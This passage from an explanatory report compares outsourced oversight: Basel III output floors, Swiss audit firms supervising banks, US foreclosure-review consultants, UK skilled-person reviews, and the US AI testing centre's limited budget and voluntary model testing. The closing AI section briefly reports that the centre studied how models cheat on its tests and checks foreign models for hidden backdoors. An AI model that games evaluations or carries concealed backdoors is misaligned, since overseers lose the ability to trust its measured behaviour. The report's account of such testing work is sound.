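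If the standard approach still requires $8 million for the loan in the earlier example, a bank with only such loans would have to hold at least $5.8 million for each one. A bank that reports a PD of 0.25% would need $5.8 million instead of $3.96 million. But a bank that reports 0.5% when the true PD is 1% would still lower its requirement by $1.59 million, compared with $1.82 million without the floor.

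The floor also applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. A bank with one loan at 0.25% and another at 2% has a modelled requirement of $13.15 million. The combined floor is $11.6 million, so the bank can understate the risk of either loan a little further before the floor has any effect.

A floor is attractive to a supervisor that cannot check everything, because enforcing it takes no extra examiners to look inside the model. Leitner and Yilmaz cite Blum (2008), who found that a simple limit on borrowing can help when a regulator has little ability to audit or penalise banks. Colliard disagrees, arguing that such a limit mainly restricts lending by safe banks, whose modelled requirements are lowest. When those banks lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks have more to gain by choosing an optimistic model and lending more. Colliard extends this objection to floors.

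Colliard attributes the disagreement partly to Blum's assumption of only two types of bank, and prefers to make capital requirements less sensitive to a bank's reported risk at every level. Neither argument establishes how large the effects would be. Basel Committee figures reported in Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* suggested that the floor would constrain about a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

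### Where the floor stands in 2026

The floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025 (Basel Committee, 2025). The standards let countries phase it in over five years, so a floor in effect may still be below 72.5%.

Most of the Basel III framework already applies in the European Union, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from 1 January 2027, two years later than first planned, Eurofi (2026) reports. Banks there may keep their existing models of trading risk for another year, in case Britain wants to match the American rules. Canada had adopted the floor, but in February 2025 its supervisor paused further increases indefinitely and promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them, Investment Executive reports.

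The United States is moving to drop internal models for loans entirely. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and a standard approach, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. This already works like a floor set at 100% of the standard result, so a bank cannot use its own models to lower its requirement below that level.

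In March 2026 US regulators proposed to end the double calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a single method for the largest banks, which would use standard charges for credit risk but keep internal models for trading risk, where daily data make them easier to test. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the regulators rejected the Basel floor for those trading models.

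The new rules are not yet final. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that on 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote that month. If the Federal Reserve adopts the rules as proposed, the largest US banks' default estimates will stop affecting the capital they hold against loans. The rules will instead assign each type of loan a fixed charge, so supervisors will not replace the banks' estimates with their own.

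## Audit firms as bank supervisors in Switzerland

In Switzerland, audit firms chosen and paid by the banks do much of the work of checking that banks obey the rules. The firms report to the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), which supervises banks, insurers and asset managers. In most other countries, bank supervisors use their own examiners for this work and bring in audit firms only for particular jobs, according to *Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), a report by the Swiss finance ministry (EFD).

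The system dates from the Banking Act of 1934, which required outside auditors to inspect banks every year and created a federal commission to act on their reports. FINMA took over the commission's work in 2009 and kept the system of outside audits.

### From a risk analysis to a report

In a regulatory audit, an audit firm checks whether a bank meets the legal conditions for doing business, such as holding enough capital, controlling its risks and preventing money laundering. This differs from an ordinary audit, where the auditor tests whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, mainly for shareholders and lenders.

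Under FINMA's *Auditing of banks and securities firms*, the audit firm rates the risk in each area of a bank's business and sends the ratings to FINMA on a standard form within four months of the end of the bank's financial year. The higher the risk that remains after allowing for the bank's controls, the more often and more deeply the firm must audit that area. FINMA sorts banks into five categories, from the largest (category 1) to the smallest (category 5). It works out the audit plan for banks in categories 1 and 2 in discussion with the auditor, while the others follow a standard plan. A small bank without serious weaknesses can ask to reduce its audits to one every two or three years.

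An audit is either a full audit or a lighter "critical assessment". In a full audit, the firm states that the bank complies with the rules. In a critical assessment, it states only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise. The firm reports any irregularities to FINMA and often returns to check that the bank has corrected them.

The firm that carries out a bank's regulatory audit usually audits its accounts as well, according to *Detailed Assessment of Observance Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (Seal and O’Doherty, 2025), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Seal and O’Doherty warn that a problem the firm overlooks in one audit may also go unnoticed in the other. The bank can also negotiate both fees together, so a firm that is strict in the regulatory audit risks losing two contracts. When the IMF's team visited in late 2024, a single firm was auditing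 every bank in the top two categories.

### Banks and insurers under one regulator

FINMA publishes what audit firms charge, so readers can compare the firms' share of supervision costs across industries. The last column below, calculated from the 2025 shares, shows the audit fees for each franc that FINMA itself charged.

| Sector | Audit firms' share of costs | FINMA's share | Audit fees per franc charged by FINMA |
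|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46% | 54% | 0.85 francs |
| Insurance | 13% | 87% | 0.15 francs |
| Whole financial market | 33% | 67% | 0.49 francs |

Audit firms charged an average of 227 francs an hour for regulatory audits and 125 francs for audits of accounts. The regulatory rate was highest for category 1 banks, at 275 francs, and lowest for the smallest banks. FINMA attributes the variation partly to the complexity of the work.

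FINMA relies on auditors much more in banking than in insurance, where it does most of the supervision itself. A shortage of staff across the organisation cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of supervision have the same management and the same general limits on staff. The law explains part of it. FINMA may inspect an insurer at any time, but the Banking Act lets it inspect a bank directly only if the bank's economic importance, the complexity of the matter or the approval of an internal model makes this necessary.

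Despite the restriction, FINMA can usually make a case for a visit. In 2025 it carried out 113 on-site inspections at banks and 43 at insurers, according to its *Supervisory activity by sector*. Habit probably matters too, because banks and their supervisor had worked through auditors for 75 years before FINMA existed. The cost figures show that FINMA can supervise a large industry mainly with its own staff, but not which industry gets better supervision.

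### A shortage that FINMA partly chose

Seal and O'Doherty call the lack of resources "the overriding factor" that has kept FINMA from doing more in-depth supervision. Its resources stayed roughly constant from 2012 to 2021 and have grown by about 10% a year since.

FINMA charges its costs to the firms it supervises and has the legal authority to expand, so taxpayer funding was not the constraint. Seal and O’Doherty say FINMA held back its own hiring because of strong industry lobbying and a culture that put competitiveness and low costs ahead of supervision. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, must also adopt the rules on FINMA's levies and approve its rules on staff.

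FINMA's average number of staff rose from 634 to 698 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Schweizer Behörde verstärkt Banken-Kontrolle und sieht Immobilien-Risiko* (2026), and the agency intends to stay below 1,000 in the long term. The extra staff have brought some work in house. According to the IMF's assessors, on-site inspections have increased by about 30% from their level before 2019, which suggests that the shortage of staff was an obstacle. The number of bank inspections rose only from 111 to 113 in 2025, though FINMA also held more in-depth meetings with banks' managers and plans longer inspections from 2026.

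UBS, the country's one remaining global bank, accounted for 42 of the 113 inspections, leaving 71 for all other banks. FINMA generally inspects banks in the two smallest categories only when it sees signs of trouble. It therefore relies most on auditors at these banks, where it is also least likely to discover problems the auditors missed.

### What the auditors miss

The IMF's main objection is that a regulatory audit differs from a supervisor's inspection. An auditor can confirm that a bank has a risk committee that meets, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the bank's managers listen to the committee and whether the business would survive a bad recession. Auditors told FINMA that they could not comment on failures of management.

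Auditors also missed problems that were within their scope. In 2024 alone, FINMA made extensive findings in core areas that the auditors had not reported. Seal and O'Doherty do not say how many findings there were, and FINMA mostly visits large or risky banks, so the gap may be smaller at other banks.

The two assessors partly blame FINMA, which gives auditors detailed guidance in only a couple of areas. Each firm decides what counts as high risk, so FINMA cannot be sure that two firms mean the same thing by it. FINMA replies that the risk analysis is meant to be the auditor's independent judgement, which FINMA reviews and can challenge. But its supervisors were reluctant to order more audit work, because they expected the bank to pay higher fees and FINMA to learn nothing new.

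A separate public body, the Federal Audit Oversight Authority (RAB, its German initials), licenses the auditors and rechecks some of their work. In 2025 it reviewed 34 regulatory audit files from nine firms and found 31 faults (RAB, 2026). The five largest firms averaged 0.5 faults per file, down from about 0.7 the year before. The smaller firms' average rose from about 0.8 to 2.4, mostly because of one bad case. The most common faults were weak evidence and poor reporting, followed by a lack of scepticism.

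FINMA also passed 15 complaints about auditors to the authority, which looked into 12 of them and found 16 faults. These checks can expose careless work, but an auditor can follow every auditing standard and still fail to notice that a bank is badly run.

### Auditors that FINMA appoints

For specific problems, FINMA can appoint an outside expert, called a mandatary, to investigate a bank, monitor how it fixes the problems, or run it in a crisis. FINMA chooses the mandatary, usually from a public list of 106 approved candidates, and sets the task and fee rates, but the bank or other firm under review pays.

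FINMA awarded 48 of these mandates in 2025, up from 30 in 2024. The 2025 mandates had cost 33.2 million francs by mid-February 2026, an average of about 690,000 francs each.

FINMA's staff told the IMF that reports from auditors FINMA had appointed were notably better than the standard regulatory audits. The bank pays in both cases, so payment by the bank cannot alone explain the difference. This is consistent with the field experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly after the plants lost the power to choose them, although the researchers also changed the source of payment. But the Swiss comparison is only the opinion of staff who wanted the power to appoint all auditors. Auditors appointed by FINMA also get a specific question to answer, which may be enough to make their reports more useful than standard audits.

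Seal and O'Doherty recommend that FINMA decide what every regulatory audit covers and pay for the audit directly. They see this as an interim step and want FINMA to eventually take over all on-site supervision and stop relying on the audits.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, had given similar advice in early 2024. According to finews, a Swiss financial news site, the Board thought FINMA should appoint and pay the auditors itself to deal with conflicts of interest. The site added that FINMA would need far more resources to check everything on its own.

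The Swiss authorities rejected many of the IMF's conclusions. They pointed out that its 2014 assessment had found a high level of compliance and that Switzerland had tightened its rules since. But they focused their reply on FINMA's legal powers and on capital rules, and did not defend the audits.

### What Credit Suisse does and does not prove

Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two global banks, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew money at unprecedented speed. The authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. If auditors had kept the bank's problems from FINMA, the failure would be strong evidence against delegating supervision to audit firms.

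Seal and O'Doherty found that FINMA clearly understood Credit Suisse's weaknesses and had intervened repeatedly. The EFD reports that FINMA had for years criticised unclear responsibilities, a weak leadership culture and poor risk management, but the bank never fixed these problems permanently. From 2010 to 2022, Credit Suisse paid 39.8 billion francs in bonuses while making cumulative losses of 33.7 billion.

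FINMA lacked the legal means to make the bank change. In practice, it could use its formal powers only after a bank had broken a rule or was close to failing. It could not impose fines. An appeal normally suspended FINMA's order, and if FINMA lifted the suspension, a court could reimpose it. One large bank, which the assessors do not name, fought an extra capital charge in the courts from 2016 to 2024 before losing.

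Better audits would have done little about this. Swiss law contained few binding standards for risk management, so an auditor checking compliance had few rules to apply to the failings that worried FINMA. Credit Suisse looked strong as a group, but the capital rules had allowed its parent company to hold too little capital against its stakes in subsidiaries, which limited its options in the crisis. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that the bank complied with those rules, much as Bear Stearns met its capital requirement until the end.

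Whether FINMA lacked powers or failed to use them, its problem was acting on what it knew. The Swiss Bankers Association argues that the crisis exposed a failure to use existing powers, not a lack of them, according to Reuters' *Schweizer Bankenverband stellt sich gegen strengere Aufsichtsregeln*. The IMF's assessors partly support this view. The law lets FINMA act on "other irregularities" even when a bank hasn't broken the rules, and the assessors found no record that it had ever used this power against a bank, though they heard doubts that the courts would back it.

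Credit Suisse's collapse is a poor test of the audits, because FINMA supervised the largest banks more directly than smaller ones. The failure of a small bank that FINMA had rarely visited would be better evidence.

### The proposals of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council opened a consultation on changes to banking law, which would let FINMA intervene earlier and fine banks, according to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). FINMA would also gain the right to inspect any bank at any time. Banks would still choose and pay their auditors, but under new conditions:

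- FINMA would have to approve a bank's choice of a new audit firm. At present the bank only has to inform it.
- FINMA could forbid a change of auditor intended to undermine supervision, for instance to escape a strict one.
- A bank would have to change its audit firm after 14 years.
- The audit oversight authority could fine audit firms for serious breaches.

The ban on changing auditors to escape a strict one most directly addresses the conflict of interest, but it may be hard to enforce because a bank can say it changed firms to save money. The 14-year limit is weaker because an auditor can still spend more than a decade trying to keep the client, and the client then picks the next auditor.

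An outline from June 2025 was stricter, with a change of firm after ten years and yearly approval by FINMA. The government relaxed both to reduce costs. According to finews' *Beschluss*, the auditors' association EXPERTsuisse estimated that the concessions and a narrower scope cut the yearly cost of the new audit rules from 21.5 million francs to 12.7 million. The saving of 8.8 million francs is about a quarter of what FINMA's mandataries cost in 2025.

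The government also considered ending the use of auditors as supervisors at the systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole economy. It rejected this because FINMA would need too many extra resources. Few governments say so plainly that they keep outside assessors because the regulator's capacity is limited. But FINMA could charge the banks for the extra work, and the banks would no longer pay for supervisory audits. Recruiting the examiners might be harder than funding them, especially if FINMA keeps its staff below 1,000.

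The government had a different reason for not having FINMA appoint auditors directly, which was that public procurement law would make the process disproportionately laborious. FINMA already appoints dozens of mandataries a year, so it can choose auditors itself, but choosing them for every firm it supervises would be a much bigger job.

FINMA (2026) supports the package as a whole. The bankers' association accepts some reforms for the biggest banks but opposes turning FINMA into a "Superbehörde", or super-authority (SBVg, 2026). The business federation economiesuisse objects specifically to the rules for auditors. In *Strengthen financial stability with moderate regulation* (2026), it asks for convincing evidence that fines, new liability risks or a compulsory change of audit firm would help.

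That request is fair for the 14-year limit, since neither the IMF's findings nor the failure of Credit Suisse shows that long contracts caused auditors to miss problems. The evidence for letting FINMA choose the auditor is better but still limited, and the government left that option out. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, and the changes could take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

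## Consultants paid by the firms they review: US foreclosures and UK skilled persons

Swiss audit firms inspect banks on a regular timetable. American and British regulators also use private reviewers paid by the firm under review, but usually because they have found or suspect a problem. In the United States, mortgage companies had spent about $2 billion on a review of home foreclosures when regulators stopped most of it. The review had not established which borrowers the companies had harmed.

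### The orders of 2011

A mortgage servicer collects a borrower's payments and, if the borrower falls behind, starts foreclosure, which can lead to the loss of the home. In September 2010 allegations emerged that servicers' staff were signing foreclosure papers without checking them. Regulators examined 14 large servicers and found serious weaknesses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered the servicers to correct the problems.

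Each servicer had to hire a consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, identify borrowers who had lost money through its errors, and recommend compensation. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The servicer proposed and paid the consultant. The regulators looked into the consultant's past work for the servicer and approved the contract. The consultant reviewed a selection of files, plus the file of any eligible borrower who asked.

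The orders allowed 120 days for the review. Two years later, Daniel Stipano, the OCC's deputy chief counsel, called that deadline "astounding" at a Senate Banking Committee hearing (*Outsourcing Accountability*, 2013). The OCC had expected another file review of the kind it often told banks to hire consultants for. Most of those banks were small and lacked the expertise to fix a problem themselves.

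### Fourteen teams, fourteen methods

Seven firms supplied the 14 teams of consultants, and more than ten law firms advised them. A single loan file could exceed 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. Each team wrote its own questions to test for errors, about 2,600 in one case and 16,000 in another.

The regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, often after the teams had started work. Each new piece could mean new questions, retraining and a second look at finished files. The guidance still did not settle what a borrower should get if a key document was missing. The consultant was to count this as the servicer's error and wait for further instructions. Law firms disagreed about what state law required, and some teams checked county and court rules that others ignored.

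For the samples, the regulators specified a margin of error of 3% and a confidence level of 95%, but not the error rate that consultants should expect, which also affects how large a sample needs to be. Eight teams assumed no errors, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. As a result, some teams sampled about 100 loans in a category and investigated further if they found one error, while others sampled about 370 and investigated further only if they found five.

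Both rules were consistent with the guidance. If 3% of the loans in a category had errors, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). But the same formula shows that the two rules treated less common errors very differently.

| True share of loans with errors | Chance of finding at least 1 error in 100 loans | Chance of finding at least 5 errors in 370 loans |
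|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 31% |
| 2% | 87% | 86% |
| 3% | 95% | 99% |

Some categories contained as many as 50,000 loans, so a 1% error rate could affect 500 borrowers. Whether anyone looked for those borrowers depended partly on which consultant their servicer had hired.

The regulators wanted consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, but had no way to tell when a consultant had done enough. GAO suggested drawing a random sample from all of each servicer's borrowers. If the sample implied that 20,000 people had suffered harm and the consultant had found 5,000, the regulators would know that the work was unfinished. Most consultants did draw such a sample, but the regulators had not asked for one, and the samples weren't designed to estimate an overall error rate.

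### What the regulators checked

GAO studied how the consultants' methods differed. The Treasury Department's inspector general examined how the OCC supervised them, finishing its fieldwork in August 2012, while the reviews were still running. Its report, *Safety and Soundness* (2013), credits the OCC with an oversight framework that included weekly meetings and progress reports. But the OCC had no comprehensive process for testing a sample of finished files to see whether the consultants had judged them correctly. It also did not directly verify that consultants had counted the eligible loans properly or followed the sampling guidance. Officials said they had been reassured by talking to the consultants.

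The OCC said it had planned to test the results but did not because few reviews were complete, its examiners were busy with servicers' plans for compensation, and the orders then changed. It had some reason to wait for finished work, but by the end of 2012 the consultants had completed about 100,000 files, which was plenty to sample.

The check on consultants' independence relied heavily on what they disclosed. The OCC barred firms from reviewing their own earlier work but accepted firms that had done other work for the same servicer, because it thought too few firms had the skills and staff. One consultant, Allonhill, had not listed all its previous work for the servicer it was reviewing. The OCC found out after approving the firm and removed it in May 2012. The inspector general took this as a sign that monitoring had worked in that case, though the OCC had not documented its monitoring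 consistently and the summaries of its weekly meetings came from the servicers.

The consultants checked their own work. PwC, which worked for four servicers, used three levels of review and a separate quality team. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked the consultants how often a second reviewer had found the first one wrong. Promontory could not give a figure from memory, and PwC and Deloitte said their contracts did not let them answer. Internal checks may well improve the work, but outsiders cannot judge how reliable it is without the results of those checks.

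### The bill, and the decision to stop

By November 2012, servicers had paid their consultants about $2 billion. The inspector general found that by the end of December the consultants had finished 29% of the 293,000 files they had selected and under 4% of the 408,000 that borrowers had asked them to review. No borrower had received any compensation. The spending comes to roughly $20,000 for each finished file, although some of it paid for setup and for files still in progress.

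Senator Sherrod Brown said at the hearing that two of the consulting firms had at first expected their work to bring in $5 million to $8 million. PwC disclosed its fees for three servicers, and the table compares those fees with the cash the servicers later had to pay borrowers, as listed in GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

| Servicer | PwC's fee | Cash for borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | $190 million | $80 million |
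| Citibank | $175 million | $307 million |
| SunTrust | $60 million | $63 million |

Consultants expected to charge at least another $2 billion to finish, which would have brought servicers' spending on the reviews to more than $4 billion. The OCC estimated that borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion if the 6.5% rate of financial harm in the finished files held for the whole population.

In January 2013 the regulators announced that most of the servicers would stop their reviews. By the end of that summer, the number of servicers had grown to 16, and 15 of them had agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion in help such as easier loan terms. The other, OneWest, continued its review.

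Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000, but at 14 of the 15 servicers they did not depend on proof of harm. *Foreclosure Review* (Evans 2013), GAO's testimony to the Senate, explains that under the original plan a consultant paid by the servicer would have read the borrower's file and decided what had gone wrong. Under the new plan, the servicer made the assessment itself, sorting borrowers into categories using facts in its own records, such as whether it had approved a change to the loan.

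Borrowers as a group probably gained from the change. GAO recalculated the likely compensation using the highest harm rate at any servicer, 23.9%, and got $3.7 billion, still less than the settlement. But the settlement also paid borrowers whom their servicers had treated properly. The OCC's estimate implied an average of more than $4,000 per harmed borrower, whereas the settlement averaged under $900 per borrower, harmed or not. American Banker reported that more than half of the borrowers in the main settlement would receive $300.

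The 6.5% figure was also weak evidence. The consultants had finished only about 14% of the files, and these were not a random sample. The rate ranged from 0.6% at one servicer to 23.9% at another, and nobody could say how much of that gap was due to the servicers' conduct rather than the consultants' methods.

Stipano told the senators that the fees already paid had not affected the settlement, though he could not speak for the banks. Future fees did affect it because, according to GAO, the OCC had used the projected cost of finishing the reviews to estimate what servicers might be willing to pay. Ending the reviews therefore left more money for borrowers, and ending them a year earlier might have left even more.

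### Whose job it was

At the hearing in April 2013, Senator Jack Reed asked why the regulators had delegated "an essential regulatory function" to companies under contract to the banks. Stipano replied that to do the work itself, the OCC would have had to "triple or quadruple" its staff or more or less shut down its ordinary supervision. Hiring the consultants directly would have required competitive bidding, and he expected legal challenges to delay the start for a very long time. The banks could not do the work, he said, because they had caused the problem.

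The argument about staff is convincing, since PwC alone had 1,500 people on the reviews when they stopped, and no regulator keeps that many examiners in reserve. But it justifies only the use of outsiders, and the OCC said it let servicers choose them because of procurement law, not money. Reed replied that large federal programmes manage competitive bidding all the time, and that the agencies should ask Congress to change any rule that prevented this. The Federal Reserve's witness, Richard Ashton, did not think his agency had looked into whether it could hire consultants itself.

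Stipano said the contracts made clear that consultants answered to the regulators, and PwC and Deloitte said they had worked on that basis. Konrad Alt of Promontory agreed with Brown that working for regulators while banks paid the fees was an inherent conflict, and he called regulatory oversight the main protection against it. That makes the lack of tests on finished files more serious, because the consultants were relying on the regulators to show that their work was sound.

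The OCC also had no written standards for consultants' independence, although nearly a third of its legal actions since 2008 had required a bank to hire a consultant. It had warned one of the seven firms in writing more than once to improve, but would not tell the senators which firm, so future clients and regulators could not take the warnings into account. Stipano conceded that the OCC would act differently if it had the choice again, and the agency later told the committee that it was writing guidance for its examiners.

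The OCC asked Congress for power to penalise consultants directly because existing law posed "significant jurisdictional obstacles", according to National Mortgage News' *OCC Seeks Enforcement Powers against Bank Consultants*. Representative Maxine Waters introduced a bill with strict rules on conflicts of interest. Either change might discourage biased work, but the regulator's staff would still have to detect it.

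### Skilled persons in the United Kingdom

Britain has a standing system for such reviews. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, require a report by an outside expert on a firm it is concerned about. The expert, known in the Act as a "skilled person", is usually a company.

The FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the reviewer. The firm can nominate one and, if the FCA approves, sign the contract. Or the FCA can contract directly with a company from a panel, after considering the company's skills, staff, price and conflicts of interest.

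In the year to March 2026, the FCA commissioned 31 reviews from 11 companies. The regulated firm appointed the reviewer in 26 cases and the FCA did in five. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million each, including amounts firms had paid in earlier years. From April to June 2026, the FCA commissioned eight more reviews, and the firm appointed the reviewer each time.

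| | US foreclosure review | UK skilled person reviews, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulators set the topics; consultants designed the tests | FCA sets the scope of each review |
| Choice of reviewer | Servicer, with regulators' approval | Firm, with FCA's approval, in 26 cases; FCA in 5 |
| Who pays | Servicer | Firm |
| Scale | About 700,000 files, under orders covering 14 servicers at first | 31 separate reviews |
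| Cost | About $2 billion, mostly for unfinished work | £47.6 million for 19 completed reviews |
| Checking | Meetings and progress reports; no comprehensive testing of finished files | FCA receives each report; its annual figures do not measure quality |

The British reviews are easier to control because each covers one firm and a limited set of questions. Differences between reviewers' methods also do less harm there, because their results don't have to match. In the American review, similar borrowers at different servicers were supposed to get similar treatment, so any difference between the 14 methods could be unfair to some borrowers.

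The FCA's panel is also an answer to Stipano's objection about procurement. Companies on it have already passed a selection process that satisfies British procurement law, so the FCA doesn't have to start the selection from scratch when it needs a reviewer. A US regulator could set up a similar panel before the next crisis, if federal law allowed it.

The FCA let the firm appoint the reviewer in more than four-fifths of cases, even though it could have appointed one from its own panel. The firm would pay either way, so the price of the review cannot explain this. Part of the reason may be that running an appointment takes staff time, and a firm may cooperate better with a reviewer it picked. The FCA says it decides case by case. It can veto the firm's choice, but reviewers still depend on firms for most nominations.

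### A cost that moves but does not shrink

Levies fund both the FCA and the OCC, so the industry would have paid whether public examiners or private reviewers did the work. One clear advantage of making the firm under review pay is that well-run competitors don't share the bill.

Having firms pay for the reviews does not make them cheap. If a British supervisor costs £120,000 a year, including overheads, £47.6 million would employ about 400 supervisors for a year. They could not simply have replaced the reviewers, who bring specialist skills for a few months and then leave. But a regulator that had to pay £2.5 million from its own budget for each review would probably consider more often whether a narrower one would be enough. The foreclosure regulators saw reports of the consultants' costs, and Stipano said the amount had not driven the decision to stop. The OCC's memorandum, cited by GAO,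 lists mounting costs as a reason, but by then they had reached $1.7 billion.

Checking the reviewers would have cost the OCC and the Federal Reserve far less than replacing them. Their examiners could have redone 100 randomly chosen files from each of the 14 teams. If a team had misjudged 3% of its files, the sample would have included at least one mistake about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic the consultants used. At 50 hours a file, the 1,400 files would have taken 70,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 examiners. The examiners would also have needed one agreed definition of an error, and writing it early would have spared the consultants some of their repeated work.

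Forty examiners is still a lot to take from other duties, and the money servicers paid their consultants would not have supplied them. In 2013 the OCC told the inspector general that it had put a single examination team in charge of testing the continuing reviews. By then it had only two servicers left to oversee, and one was about to settle.

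## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre can't order an AI company to do anything, whereas American bank regulators could order a mortgage company to hire a reviewer. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then gave it its current name in 2026 because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

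The centre mainly studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its staff test models before their public release (pre-deployment testing) and examine models already in use. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they look for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also check foreign models for hidden backdoors and help industry write voluntary standards.

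The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its staff therefore judge how dangerous American models are while working for an office that is supposed to defend those models abroad.

### Agreements without obligations

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse.

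Companies don't have to submit their models for testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither companies nor the rest of the government has to act on the testers' findings. A company could therefore release a model despite an alarming result.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the system voluntary. Companies may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that one earlier draft allowed 90 days and another would have made the review compulsory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the detailed framework by the start of August but still had not released it in September. Neither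 the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would examine each model. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. If the agency had too few reviewers to finish on time, models could therefore be released without a completed review.

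### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, as a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted when it asked Congress for more. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, bringing its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

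The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a set of jobs. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours a larger centre, estimated that doing all of them would cost $84 million a year. It estimated that a minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry, would cost $26 million.

The estimate assumes that each member of staff costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The think tank added 10% for other overheads, then 18% of the new total, made up of 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. Each post therefore costs $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18, or about $454,000. Dividing each proposed budget by that figure shows roughly how many people it would support.

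| Yearly budget | Source of the figure | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same plus the loan, 2026 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill, June 2026 | 44 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, minimal version | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, all tasks | 185 |
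| $100 million | The House bill's sponsor, July 2026 | 220 |

The calculation is sensitive to the computing allowance, which looks small for an office that runs large models. Interpreting the results is also laborious. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty.

Recruitment is hard even when there is money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that people able to test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come to the government for "tours of duty". The Institute for Progress based its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service scale in Washington, and thought senior researchers would need more. In January, Kratsios had been less keen on testing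 and told Congress that the centre should concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

The executive branch created the centre without legislation. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

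*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved the bill unanimously, but that it had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine it with others in a package that could get a vote in December. In February, four senators introduced a separate bill that would also write the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

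### Tests the centre runs itself

CAISI has perhaps a few dozen staff, but it does much more than read companies' reports. Transformer describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. The staff write their own tests and have studied how models cheat on them, using AI tools to read the records of each attempt (NIST).

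The centre's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was less favourable than the developer's own. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table uses the centre's test scores to compare V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's figures suggested it had matched.

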